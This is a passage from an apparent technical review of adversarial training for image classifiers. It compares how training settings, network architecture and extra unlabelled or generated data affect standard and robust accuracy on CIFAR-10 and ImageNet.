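3. From pass 75 of 120 onwards, both networks periodically restart from the weights of the third.

Only the third network makes predictions, so the final model is no larger than usual. The periodic restarts keep the other two networks from drifting so far apart that averaging their weights would be useless.

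In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues weakened the attacks on training images close to the decision boundary, meaning those whose classification an attack with a tenth of the budget can change. This hardly changed the network's robust accuracy, and with a suitable attack strength it raised standard accuracy. Weakening the attacks on all the other images made the network much less robust. Their method, RAAT, therefore uses weaker attacks near the boundary. It also attacks two altered copies of each image, blends the results, and adds a consistency term that encourages the network's output on the blend to match the same blend of its outputs on the two unattacked copies.

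The table compares both methods with plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy. The rows from Pang and colleagues show plain adversarial training with tuned settings and batch normalization in eval mode.

| Source | Network | Plain adversarial training | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Mo and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 84.3% / 44.4% | 89.1% / 46.1% |
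| Wang, Ye and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 82.9% / 46.7% | 83.7% / 47.9% |
| Pang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 83.5% / 48.8% | – |
| Wang, Mo and colleagues | WRN-32-10 | 87.3% / 46.1% | 91.0% / 52.9% |
| Wang, Ye and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 87.5% / 51.0% | 87.5% / 51.8% |
| Pang and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | 87.4% / 51.9% | – |

Each method matches or beats plain adversarial training on both accuracies in its own paper, but some of these gains are smaller when compared with the rows from 2020. On the wide network, the method of Wang, Mo and colleagues gains 6.8 points of robust accuracy over their own baseline but only about one point over the tuned one. Their baseline is about as robust as the network that Pang and colleagues trained with too little weight decay, which reached 46.4%. The method still gains almost four points of standard accuracy over the tuned baseline. On ResNet-18 it looks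 more like a good trade, with 5.6 points more standard accuracy than the tuned baseline and 2.7 points less robust accuracy.

The method helped less on ImageNet. At a budget of 4/255, it raised a ResNet-50's standard accuracy from 64.0% to 65.5% and its robust accuracy from 35.0% to 35.9%. Wang, Mo and colleagues also combined networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks. On the wide CIFAR-10 network, this raised AutoAttack accuracy at the $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 from 54.0% to 68.1% and gave slightly better standard accuracy than plain training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

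RAAT's gains on CIFAR-10 are around one point or less, and on ResNet-18 the tuned plain network matches it. Wang, Ye and colleagues averaged three runs and report standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.4 points, so some of the gains are probably real but small. They also added their ideas to ReBAT, an existing method that includes weight averaging, which raised standard accuracy from 82.1% to 82.8% and robust accuracy from 50.7% to 51.7%. In the same comparison, weight averaging alone gave 83.5% standard and 49.9% robust accuracy, so the combined method is more robust but not more accurate on ordinary images.

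### Training settings without adversarial training

The same settings also affect the robustness of networks trained without adversarial examples. Zimmer and Karame varied the learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size of such networks and tested them against *black-box* attacks, in which the attacker can't see the network's weights. Some of these attackers craft adversarial examples on substitute models, hoping they will also fool the target. Others query the target repeatedly and learn from its answers.

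A lower learning rate made adversarial examples from substitute models transfer less often, while a higher one made the network more resistant to repeated queries. Zimmer and Karame attribute both effects to smoothness. Networks trained with a high learning rate respond more smoothly to changes in the input, so an attacker who queries them directly needs a larger change. But substitute models tend to be smooth too, and attacks transfer more easily between similar models. The lowest learning rates also reduced standard accuracy.

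A joint search over all four settings found compromises that resisted both kinds of attack better than typical settings did. Adversarially trained networks were still more robust against both, with standard accuracy at most a few points lower, but they took far longer to train. An ordinary network that resists attacks from substitute models because it is less smooth would probably fail against an attacker who has its gradients, so this resistance isn't robust accuracy, which requires surviving every allowed change.

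### What changing one setting at a time can establish

Most results on training settings come from experiments that change one setting and hold the rest fixed. These experiments can show that a setting matters around a particular default. The weight decay result is a good example because the effect is much larger than the variation between runs, appears on two sizes of wide network and also holds for TRADES. It is enough to refute the assumption that settings with equal standard accuracy are equally good for robustness.

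These experiments provide much less evidence about the best combination of settings. Batch size seemed harmful until Pang and colleagues adjusted the learning rate along with it, and the improvements they found from separate changes were not additive. Differences of half a point, like some of those from label smoothing, are close to the variation that Wang, Ye and colleagues found between repeated runs. *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had reported that robustness depends on a few important settings in complicated ways, and that no single choice works best everywhere.

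Pang and colleagues used only CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, without extra data, which further limits the conclusions. Their networks saw each image about a hundred times, so much of the settings' effect was on how the network fit a small training set. They warn that their findings may not carry over to other datasets. In their tests of two faster kinds of adversarial training, which used 15 and 24 passes through the data, raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 increased both accuracies by only about one point. The effect could well be even smaller when there is so much data that the network rarely sees an image twice.

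Results for plain adversarial training show how much of the field's apparent progress could come from training settings. The wide network of Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Rice and colleagues used the same method on a similar network, with more weight decay and some other differences, and reached 48.6% at the end of training and 56.8% with early stopping. The 11-point improvement required no new training objective, although the test attacks differed slightly. Many papers published between these two proposed new methods, reported smaller gains, and compared their results with the older 45.8%.

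Each method's published code comes with its own weight decay, schedule and stopping point, so using that code doesn't solve the problem. The 2019 paper suggested searching automatically for the settings that give the most robustness while losing no more than a fixed amount of standard accuracy. Running the same search for the baseline and the new method would make comparisons much fairer, but it would take a lot of compute, since every candidate setting needs its own adversarial training run.

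## How architecture changes both accuracies

A network's size poorly predicts its accuracy after adversarial training. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with the same method. A DenseNet, in which layers pass their outputs directly to many later layers, had 7 million weights and reached 86.1% standard accuracy and 50.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. A wide residual network with 66 million weights reached 87.2% and 49.2%.

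Most of the networks compared below are residual networks, which are built from blocks of convolutional layers. Each convolutional layer slides small filters over the image and produces one grid of numbers, called a channel, per filter. A network's *width* is its number of channels, and its *depth* is its number of layers or blocks. Blocks are grouped into stages, and each new stage usually halves the height and width of the grids and doubles the number of channels. WRN-34-10, the usual wide residual network for CIFAR-10, has 34 layers in three stages of five blocks each, with ten times as many channels as the thinnest version.

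### Width

Mądry and colleagues found that small networks could fail completely in adversarial training, and many later papers routinely used wide ones. In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) studied the effects of the extra width. They point out that a network is robust on an image if it labels the unmodified image correctly and no allowed change alters its answer. They define *perturbation stability* as the share of images that meet the second condition, whether or not the answer is right.

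They trained 34-layer networks of three widths with TRADES, whose weight $\beta$ on stable outputs is usually 6. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results under a 20-step PGD attack, both at $\beta = 6$ and at the best $\beta$ for each width.

| Width | $\beta$ | Standard accuracy | Stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% |
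| 1 | 9 (best) | 73.8% | 71.9% | 48.0% |
| 5 | 12 (best) | 81.6% | 72.0% | 55.6% |
| 10 | 18 (best) | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% |

At $\beta=6$, wider networks have higher standard accuracy but are less stable, and going from width 5 to width 10 does not improve robust accuracy. When $\beta$ is tuned separately for each width, the widest network is the most robust. Stability is then about 72% at every width, so the wider networks' advantage seems to come from labelling more images correctly.

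Raising $\beta$ from 6 to 18 lowered the widest network's standard accuracy by 2.7 points and raised its robust accuracy by 2.2 points, which is an ordinary tradeoff. Plain adversarial training left more room for improvement. When Wu and colleagues doubled the weight on the rise in loss under attack, the widest network's robust accuracy rose from 50.1% to 55.8%, while its standard accuracy fell only from 85.6% to 85.4%. The doubled weight was the largest they tried, so a larger one might have been better.

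Wu and colleagues argue that wider networks are less stable because they have larger local Lipschitz constants, meaning that their outputs change faster as the input changes. They proved that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is at most on the order of $\sqrt{mH}$ for a network of width $m$ and depth $H$. This is only an upper bound, so it allows wide networks to be less stable but doesn't show that they are. The proof also assumes that training barely moves the weights from their random starting values. Wu and colleagues found better evidence when they estimated the constants during training, and the wider networks did have larger ones.

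Tuning $\beta$ on a wide network takes a lot of compute. Wu and colleagues found that the best ratio between the two parts of the loss is roughly the same at every width, so they measured it on a thin network and then adjusted $\beta$ automatically while training the wide one. For width 10 this gave a $\beta$ of about 16 and the same robust accuracy as a manual search, in 50 GPU hours instead of 192.

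### Where in the network to put capacity

Huang and colleagues varied the 34-layer design by putting 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks in each of its three stages, which gave 125 networks. The standard arrangement, 5-5-5, ranked 45th in robust accuracy. The best was 9-7-1, which has about half as many weights as the standard one, and all of the top five had one or three blocks in the last stage. Some networks with 20 million weights were more robust than networks with over 80 million.

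Removing blocks from either of the first two stages made the network less robust. Removing some blocks from the last stage made it more robust, but removing the whole stage left robust accuracy two points below that of the standard network. Narrowing the last stage worked about as well as shortening it. With widths of 10-10-4 instead of 10-10-10, the network had 17 million weights, 87.0% standard accuracy and 55.0% accuracy under PGD, compared with roughly 52% under PGD for the standard network.

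Doubling the widths from 10-10-4 to 20-20-8 makes the network the same size as a uniform network of width 12, so the two can be compared. The table shows standard accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy, on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Width 12-12-12 | Width 20-20-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial | 87.2% / 49.2% | 87.9% / 50.0% |
| TRADES | 84.6% / 51.8% | 86.0% / 53.5% |
| Robust self-training, 500,000 extra images | 90.4% / 61.0% | 90.6% / 61.6% |

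Both accuracies rise in every row, but part of the gain may come from extra computation. The two networks have almost the same number of weights, but the one with widths 20, 20 and 8 takes twice as much computation as the one with width 12 in all three stages. At equal width, a block has four times as many weights as a block in the stage before but applies them at a quarter as many positions, so it takes the same amount of computation in any stage. A stage's computation grows with the square of its width, so the totals are proportional to $20^2+20^2+8^2=864$ and $3\times12^2=432$. The 10-10-4 network doesn't have this problem, since it has fewer weights than the standard network and also takes less computation.

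Huang and colleagues also explain their result through Lipschitz constants. They derive an upper bound on the network's constant by multiplying one factor per layer, so the bound grows with width and exponentially with depth. But the bound is for random weights, and it doesn't explain why the last stage is the harmful one. They suggest that the last stage matters most because it is closest to the output, and they measured a drop in the whole network's constant when they shrank that stage.

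On ImageNet, where residual networks usually have four stages, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, looked for a rule that would apply to any number of stages. For a network with $n$ stages, where stage $i$ has $D_i$ blocks and $W_i$ channels, they define the width-depth ratio as

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{W_i}{D_i}.$$

The sum leaves out the last stage because of the finding that shrinking it helps. The standard ResNet-50 has depths of 3-4-6-3 and widths of 64-128-256-512, so its ratio is

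$$\frac13\left(\frac{64}{3}+\frac{128}{4}+\frac{256}{6}\right)=\frac{21.3+32+42.7}{3}=32.$$

Peng and colleagues adversarially trained randomly generated networks of about ResNet-50's size and found that both standard and robust accuracy tended to fall as the ratio of width to depth rose. The most robust networks had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5, so they were deeper and narrower than ResNet-50. Training became unstable when the ratio was near zero. For their own version of ResNet-50, they chose depths of 5-8-13-1, which the group's earlier paper *RobArch* (2023) had found to be best, and widths of 36-72-140-270. The ratios for the first three stages are 7.2, 9 and 10.8, which average 9.0. Changing only the depths and widths raised standard accuracy by 1.8 points and robust accuracy by 3.3.

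The range may not apply outside ImageNet. WRN-34-10 has a ratio of 48. The 9-7-1 and 20-20-8 networks of Huang and colleagues have ratios of about 32 and 96, yet both are more robust than the uniform networks they were compared with. Both studies therefore support shrinking the last stage, but the ratio seems more like a useful rule for one family of networks. The success of deep, narrow networks is also hard to reconcile with a Lipschitz bound that grows exponentially with depth, which is a reason not to design networks by that bound.

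### Activation functions, channel weighting and the first layers

Peng and colleagues then changed three other components of ResNet-50, one after another. The table shows ImageNet results after a fast form of adversarial training, with robust accuracy measured against ten-step PGD at 4/255.

| Network | Weights | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.7M | 56.1% | 30.6% |
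| + new depths and widths | 25.8M | 57.9% | 33.9% |
| + new first layers | 25.9M | 58.0% | 34.9% |
| + squeeze-and-excitation | 26.2M | 60.2% | 36.4% |
| + smooth activation | 26.2M | 62.0% | 39.7% |

With full adversarial training, the combined changes raised the ResNet-50's standard accuracy from 63.9% to 70.2% and its AutoAttack accuracy from 35.0% to 44.1%. Both accuracies were higher than those of an unmodified wide network with 127 million weights. Each gain was at least four times as large as the corresponding gain from Wang, Mo and colleagues' training method on a ResNet-50.

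The layers that first process the image are called the *stem*. ResNet-50's stem halves the image's resolution twice before the first stage. Moving the second reduction into the first stage raised robust accuracy by 2.5 points and standard accuracy by 1.0. Vision transformers usually cut the image into non-overlapping patches instead. A stem that did this with 4 × 4 patches raised robust accuracy by 1.1 points and lowered standard accuracy by 0.7, but when the patches overlapped as much as possible, it did about as well as the delayed reduction. Early layers that discard less detail seem to help both accuracies. In the cumulative table, the new stem adds much less than it did alone, so some of its benefit overlaps with the benefit of the new depths and widths.

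**Squeeze-and-excitation.** A squeeze-and-excitation block averages each channel over the whole image, feeds the averages through a small two-layer network, and uses the outputs to scale the channels. Its main setting is the reduction ratio $r$, the number of channels divided by the width of the small network's hidden layer. An earlier study reported that these blocks make networks less robust on CIFAR-10 at $r=16$. Peng and colleagues found a clear gain in robustness on ImageNet at $r=4$ and suggest that the ratio explains the disagreement. In their own tests on wide residual networks, robustness fell as $r$ rose. It dropped below that of a network without the blocks only when $r$ exceeded 32, which leaves the harm reported at $r=16$ unexplained.

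**Activation functions.** After each convolution, a network applies a nonlinear function to every number. The usual choice is ReLU, $\max(0,x)$, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that this jump weakens adversarial training because both the attack and the weight updates rely on gradients. Replacing ReLU with a smooth function raised a ResNet-50's robust accuracy on ImageNet from 33.0% to 42.3% and its standard accuracy by 0.9 points, without extra computation.

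Later results are more mixed. The table combines tests by Pang and colleagues on CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18, at 8/255) with those of Peng and colleagues on ImageNet (ResNet-50, at 4/255). Each cell gives standard accuracy, then accuracy under ten-step PGD.

| Activation | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 82.5% / 53.6% | 56.1% / 30.6% |
| Softplus | 82.8% / 54.3% | – |
| Leaky ReLU | 82.1% / 53.3% | – |
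| GELU | 80.4% / 52.2% | 57.5% / 33.1% |
| SiLU | – | 58.2% / 34.1% |
| ELU | 82.2% / 52.1% | – |
| CELU | 81.4% / 51.4% | – |
| SELU | 78.9% / 49.5% | – |
| Tanh | 80.1% / 49.1% | – |
| PReLU (learned slope) | – | 55.8% / 30.4% |

On CIFAR-10, only Softplus, $\log(1+e^x)$, beat ReLU, by just 0.7 points of robust accuracy. On wide networks its effect was smaller, and it sometimes lowered standard accuracy. GELU, which is also smooth, lowered both accuracies on CIFAR-10 and raised both on ImageNet. Pang and colleagues noticed that the functions that did badly on CIFAR-10 can output negative values. This pattern doesn't hold on ImageNet, where the best function, SiLU, can also output negative values.

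The CIFAR-10 column doesn't isolate the effect of the activation function either. ELU, CELU, SELU and Tanh did much worse at the default weight decay, so Pang and colleagues trained them with a tenth of it, and weight decay alone has a large effect on robust accuracy. Smooth activations probably help in some networks, but the gain ranges from nothing to about nine points.

Using fewer activations can raise standard accuracy in ordinary training but lower robust accuracy in adversarial training. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, applies only one activation per block instead of three, which improved its standard accuracy in ordinary training. When Peng and colleagues tried this in ResNet-50 with adversarial training, average robust accuracy fell from about 30% to 25%.

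### Separate normalization for attacked images

Adding adversarial examples to the training set usually lowers standard accuracy on ImageNet. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, reversed this with a small change to the architecture. They suspected batch normalization. Attacked images produce different activations from ordinary ones, so a mean and variance computed on a mixture of the two fit neither. Their method, AdvProp, gives the network a second set of normalization layers:

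1. Attack a batch of ordinary images, with the network using the second set.
2. Run the ordinary images through the network with the first set, and the attacked images with the second set.
3. Add the two losses and update the weights, which are shared except for the normalization layers.
4. After training, discard the second set and use the first for all predictions.

On four ResNets, standard accuracy with ordinary training ranged from 76.7% to 79.3%. Adversarial training lowered it by 1.4 to 3.2 points, while AdvProp raised it by 0.4 to 0.8 points, with larger gains on the larger networks. For ResNet-50, the change was −3.2 points with adversarial training and +0.4 with AdvProp.

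Xie and colleagues tested trained AdvProp networks on ordinary images, using either the normalization layers meant for ordinary images or those meant for attacked ones. The networks came from EfficientNet, a family of eight convolutional networks of increasing size. Using the layers meant for attacked images lowered accuracy by 3.4 points in the smallest network and 1.9 points in the largest, so large networks seem to process the two kinds of image more similarly. This may be why training on adversarial examples raised the largest network's accuracy from 84.5% to 85.1% even with ordinary normalization. AdvProp added only another 0.1 points. Size can't be the whole reason, since ResNet-200, another large network, still lost accuracy when trained on adversarial examples without the separate layers.

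The attacks were also weak. Most experiments used a budget of at most 4 on the 0–255 scale, compared with 16 in the earlier work that found harm. The smallest EfficientNet did best with a budget of 1.

Xie and colleagues don't report accuracy under attack, so AdvProp doesn't show that a robust network can be more accurate than an ordinary one. The network makes its predictions using layers trained only on ordinary images. The method doesn't require it to resist attacks when it uses those layers, so it may well still rely on non-robust features for ordinary images. Besides standard accuracy, AdvProp improved performance on some perturbations not seen in training. On images with noise, blur and similar corruptions, the largest network's error score fell from 59.4 to 52.9.

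The method also requires a lot of compute. With five attack steps, each update takes about seven gradient computations instead of one. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) found that training for fewer passes to save compute severely reduced accuracy, and redesigned the compute-heavy steps instead.

### Attention and convolution

Vision transformers use attention, which lets distant parts of an image interact directly, while a convolution only combines neighbouring pixels. Papers from 2021 onwards raised hopes that attention would make these networks more robust. In *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) tested this idea on 20 architectures. They trained all of them on CIFAR-10 with the same settings against $\ell_\infty$ attacks of 8/255, then tested them against $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks. In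 the last column of the table, an image counts as correct only if the network withstands all three attacks, so the column mostly measures transfer to unseen perturbations.

| Architecture | Standard, ordinary training | Standard, adversarial training | AutoAttack, $\ell_\infty$ | All three norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet (convolution) | 96.5% | 89.5% | 44.1% | 20.9% |
| ResNet (convolution) | 95.6% | 87.9% | 45.4% | 14.3% |
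| ViT (attention) | 86.7% | 78.8% | 38.0% | 29.2% |
| CoAtNet (both) | 90.7% | 77.7% | 39.9% | 32.2% |
| PVTv2 (attention) | 88.3% | 76.0% | 38.2% | 33.5% |
| PVTv2, smallest patches | 94.6% | 87.5% | 46.6% | 21.1% |

Convolutional networks have higher standard accuracy and higher robust accuracy against the attack used in training, while transformers do better against unseen attacks. In at least one case, adversarial training barely changes the gap in standard accuracy. ViT is 8.9 points behind ResNet after ordinary training and 9.1 points behind after adversarial training, so adversarial training lowers the standard accuracy of both networks by about the same amount.

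The last row makes it doubtful that attention itself is responsible. PVTv2 normally cuts these small images into patches of 4 × 4 pixels. With single-pixel patches, it has almost the same standard accuracy as ResNet and higher robust accuracy against the attack used in training, but it loses most of its advantage against the other two attacks. Patch size seems to matter more here than attention. The effects were smaller when Liu and colleagues replaced convolution with attention in three of CoAtNet's four stages, with standard accuracy falling by 4.9 points and accuracy against all three norms rising by 2.7 points.

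Liu and colleagues attribute the transformers' better transfer to sparse weights, since the most successful ones had many weights near zero. They cite a theory by Yin and colleagues that favours limiting the sum of absolute weights. But when they penalized that sum in a ResNet, accuracy against all three norms rose by only about two points, far less than the 15 to 19 points separating ResNet from ViT and PVTv2. Sparsity may be a result of whatever makes these networks transfer better.

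*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) reached a different ranking. It fine-tuned 40 *pretrained backbones*, networks already trained on a large dataset, with every combination of two losses (plain adversarial training and TRADES), three protocols and six datasets, for 1,440 configurations. The protocols were 50 passes over the data updating all weights, five passes updating all weights, and 50 passes updating only the final layer. Training used $\ell_\infty$ attacks of 4/255. Five tests measured accuracy on unmodified images, under $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, and on common corruptions. The overall ranking uses the Borda score. On each dataset and test, a configuration gets one point for every place it finishes above last, and its score is the sum of these points.

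After 50 full passes through the training data, a convolutional network ranked first on every dataset. The base version of ConvNeXt, pretrained on labelled images and fine-tuned with TRADES, did best overall, with an average accuracy of 66% over all datasets and tests. Among the other types of architecture, hybrids of convolution and attention did best, at about 63%, but another ConvNeXt, pretrained on captioned images, also beat them. TRADES improved convolutional and hybrid networks more than plain adversarial training did, but the two methods worked about equally well for attention networks.

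The study's robust generalization score mainly measures transfer to unseen perturbations, since three of its five tests use changes absent from fine-tuning and only one uses the attack seen in training. The study covers a narrow range of conditions, with datasets of about 1,000 to 7,000 training images and networks of at most about 90 million weights. The ranking also depends on the fine-tuning protocol. Adversarially pretrained networks took the top three places when fine-tuning lasted only five passes or trained only the final layer, but the best of them came ninth after 50 full passes.

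### Separate tuning and other datasets

Liu and colleagues gave every architecture the same training settings, while the 2025 study tuned learning rates and weight decay for each configuration. This difference could explain why convolutional networks caught up on unseen perturbations, but the 2025 study also used pretrained networks, larger images and different datasets, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of tuning. The tuning was also limited, because each configuration got 140 minutes of compute, which allows fewer trials for a large network than for a small one, and the weight $\beta$ in TRADES stayed at 1.

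Wu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that tuning can reverse a ranking, because they changed one setting on one family of networks. With plain adversarial training, the width-5 network's robust accuracy was 0.7 points higher than the width-10 network's at the default weight on the attack, but 1.4 points lower when each had its own best weight. This casts some doubt on the search by Huang and colleagues, who trained all 125 of their networks with the plain loss. Some of the large networks that ranked low might have done better with more weight on stability. The 20-20-8 network kept its lead under TRADES and two other methods, which suggests that the benefit of a smaller last stage is real, but nobody has repeated the whole search while tuning each network separately.

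Rankings also shift between datasets. Liu and colleagues found that ViT's lead over ResNet against all three norms was 15 points on CIFAR-10 but only 5 on ImageNet. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, some transformers had higher standard accuracy than the convolutional networks after adversarial training. Peng and colleagues' design changes raised AutoAttack accuracy by 6 to 9 points on ImageNet with plain adversarial training, but usually by only 1 to 3 on the CIFAR datasets. On CIFAR-100, one wide network gained 1.5 points of robust accuracy but lost 1.4 points of standard accuracy.

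Better training data can make the choice of architecture matter less. On CIFAR-10, the architectural changes raised the AutoAttack accuracy of the largest network tested, which has 267 million weights, by 1.9 points when it was trained on the original images alone. The gain fell to 1.3 points with a million generated images and to 0.4 points with 50 million, where standard accuracy stayed at 93.3%.

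## Experiments that add data, model size and compute

On CIFAR-10, extra training images have raised both standard and robust accuracy, and by more than any change of architecture. The first large gains came in 2019 from unlabelled photographs. The stability term in the TRADES loss only penalizes changes in a network's output under attack, so a network can learn this stability from unlabelled images.

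### Unlabeled photographs

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, took their images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered through web searches that includes CIFAR-10 as a small labelled subset. Most images in the collection show none of CIFAR-10's ten classes, so the researchers trained a classifier with an eleventh class for everything else. They kept the 50,000 highest-scoring images for each of the ten classes, leaving out any that closely resembled a test image. A network trained normally on CIFAR-10 then gave these 500,000 images predicted labels, called *pseudo-labels*, as in the robust self-training that Raghunathan and colleagues analysed.

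A network trained with the TRADES loss on both the original and extra images reached 89.7% standard accuracy and 62.5% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 84.9% and 55.4% for the published TRADES network. Using only a fifth of the extra images gave about half of the gain.

Carmon and colleagues also measured the effect of missing labels. They used SVHN, which comes with 531,000 extra labelled images, to compare training with the real labels and training with pseudo-labels, at a perturbation budget of 4/255.

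| Training images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| The same, plus 531,000 with pseudo-labels | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| The same, plus 531,000 with real labels | 97.5% | 86.4% |

Nearly all of the 11-point gain in robust accuracy comes from the images rather than their labels. The unlabeled photographs also help a method that guarantees robustness by adding random noise to the input many times and taking a vote of the predictions. They raised its guaranteed accuracy on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 2/255 from 58.6% to 63.8%, and its standard accuracy from 77.9% to 80.7%.

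Wrong pseudo-labels do little harm to robust accuracy. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) deliberately corrupted the pseudo-labels, and robust accuracy fell by less than ten points even when half were wrong. In ordinary training, by contrast, each point of error in the network that assigns the labels lowered standard accuracy by about 0.8 points. Robust accuracy probably suffers less because training on a mislabelled image still helps the network keep its answer stable when an adversary changes the pixels.

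Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, kept the labels of only 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and used the other 40,000 without labels. Adding the unlabeled images raised robust accuracy from 37.5% to 42.5%, while standard accuracy stayed at about 73%. With all 50,000 labels, robust accuracy was 50.0% and standard accuracy was 85.4%. In both runs that used all 50,000 images, the attack failed on about 58% of the test images that the network classified correctly. Removing labels therefore lowered standard accuracy but hardly affected stability, at least under the seven-step PGD attack in these tests.

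All three papers also proved that, in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, the extra examples needed for robustness can be unlabeled. Uesato and colleagues proved that one labeled example and on the order of $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ unlabeled ones are enough.

The unlabeled images have to be relevant. With 200,000 selected photographs, Uesato and colleagues slightly improved on TRADES, reaching 85.9% standard accuracy and 53.4% robust accuracy under a strong attack. With 500,000, these fell to 78.3% and 49.0%, which they attribute to unrelated images. Carmon and colleagues selected 500,000 images by a different method and saw a large gain. They also proved that if only a share $\alpha$ of the unlabeled data is relevant in the Gaussian model, the learner needs $1/\alpha$ times as many relevant examples. The total amount of unlabeled data needed therefore grows by a factor of $1/\alpha^2$,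 so when half of the data is irrelevant, the learner needs four times as much.

### Images from generative models

Suitable photographs are not always available, and the owners of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew the collection because it contained offensive pictures. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues instead trained an image generator on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, sampled a million new images from it, and gave them pseudo-labels. Their best generator was a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image appears.

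It is puzzling that adding generated images helps, since the generator is trained only on data that is also available to the classifier. Gowal and colleagues argue that the generated images fill gaps between the training images. For each generated image, they used another network's features to find the most similar image in a pool of training, test and generated images. The closest match was a training image in 29% of cases and a test image in another 29%. For images made by blending two training images, the closest match was a training image in 90% of cases and a test image in 4%.

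Even blurry images sampled from a Gaussian distribution fitted to each class raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 from 54.4% to 55.4%. Images from the diffusion model raised it to 60.7%.

In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) found that adding 500,000 pseudo-labelled photographs eliminated robust overfitting and increased the benefit of averaging the network's weights. They argue that averaging works best when it combines many equally good versions of the network, which late overfitting prevents. This led them to combine weight averaging with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another and so needs no extra images. CutMix alone doesn't raise the best robust accuracy, but it prevents robust accuracy from declining late in training. With weight averaging, it raised robust accuracy to 60.1%, from a previous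 best of 57.1%.

In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang and colleagues kept almost the same training procedure and replaced the generator. Generators are usually evaluated by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the distribution of their images with that of real ones, with zero meaning no measurable difference. The new diffusion model had an FID of 1.8, down from 3.3 for the old one. The table shows CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 for a large network, WRN-70-16.

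| Generated images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| 1 million, older generator | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| 100 million, older generator | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 1 million, newer generator | 92.0% | 65.5% |
| 50 million, newer generator | 93.3% | 70.7% |

The best network has 8.0 points more standard accuracy and 13.6 points more robust accuracy than the network trained without generated images. These gains are hard to reconcile with the view that most of the standard accuracy lost in adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is unavoidable. Some conflict between the two remains, since Wang and colleagues found that, with a million generated images, raising the TRADES weight $\beta$ from 2 to 5 lowered standard accuracy by 1.3 points and raised robust accuracy by 1.0 points. Raising it from 5 to 8 lowered standard accuracy further without improving robust accuracy.

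FID is an imperfect guide to how useful the images are. Gowal and colleagues found that StyleGAN2 had a slightly better FID than their diffusion model, but its images raised robust accuracy to only 58.2%. They suspect that StyleGAN2 had partly memorized the training set.

A generator can also pass on information from real photographs that the classifier was not trained on. When Wang and colleagues trained the generator only on Tiny ImageNet, a small subset of ImageNet, its images raised standard accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6% and robust accuracy from 21.6% to 23.4%. With a generator trained on all of ImageNet, standard accuracy was 65.2% and robust accuracy was 31.3%. Both classifiers trained for the same number of passes with a million generated images, so most of the difference probably comes from the additional photographs used to train the generator.

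On ImageNet itself, generated images have helped much less. When Gowal and colleagues added five million generated images to the training data of a ResNet-152, standard accuracy rose from 68.7% to 68.8% and robust accuracy at 4/255 rose from 44.4% to 45.3%. The generator may have been too weak for large photographs, or the network too small to benefit. The architectural changes of Peng and colleagues improved both accuracies on ImageNet far more.

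### From overfitting to underfitting

Wang and colleagues varied the number of generated images while keeping the length of training fixed at 400 passes. Each pass covers as many images as CIFAR-10 contains, whatever the size of the enlarged training set. The table shows the results for a WRN-28-10 under AutoAttack.

| Generated images | Standard accuracy at the end | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
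|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6% | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 50,000 | 85.5% | 55.7% | 48.9% |
| 100,000 | 87.5% | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 89.5% | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 90.6% | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 90.9% | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 5 million | 90.9% | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 50 million | 91.2% | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Robust overfitting shrinks steadily as the number of generated images grows, and is gone at 500,000. More images hardly help after that, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the network's limited capacity. The length of training explains this at least as well, because 400 passes use only about 15 million generated images and leave most of the 50 million unused.

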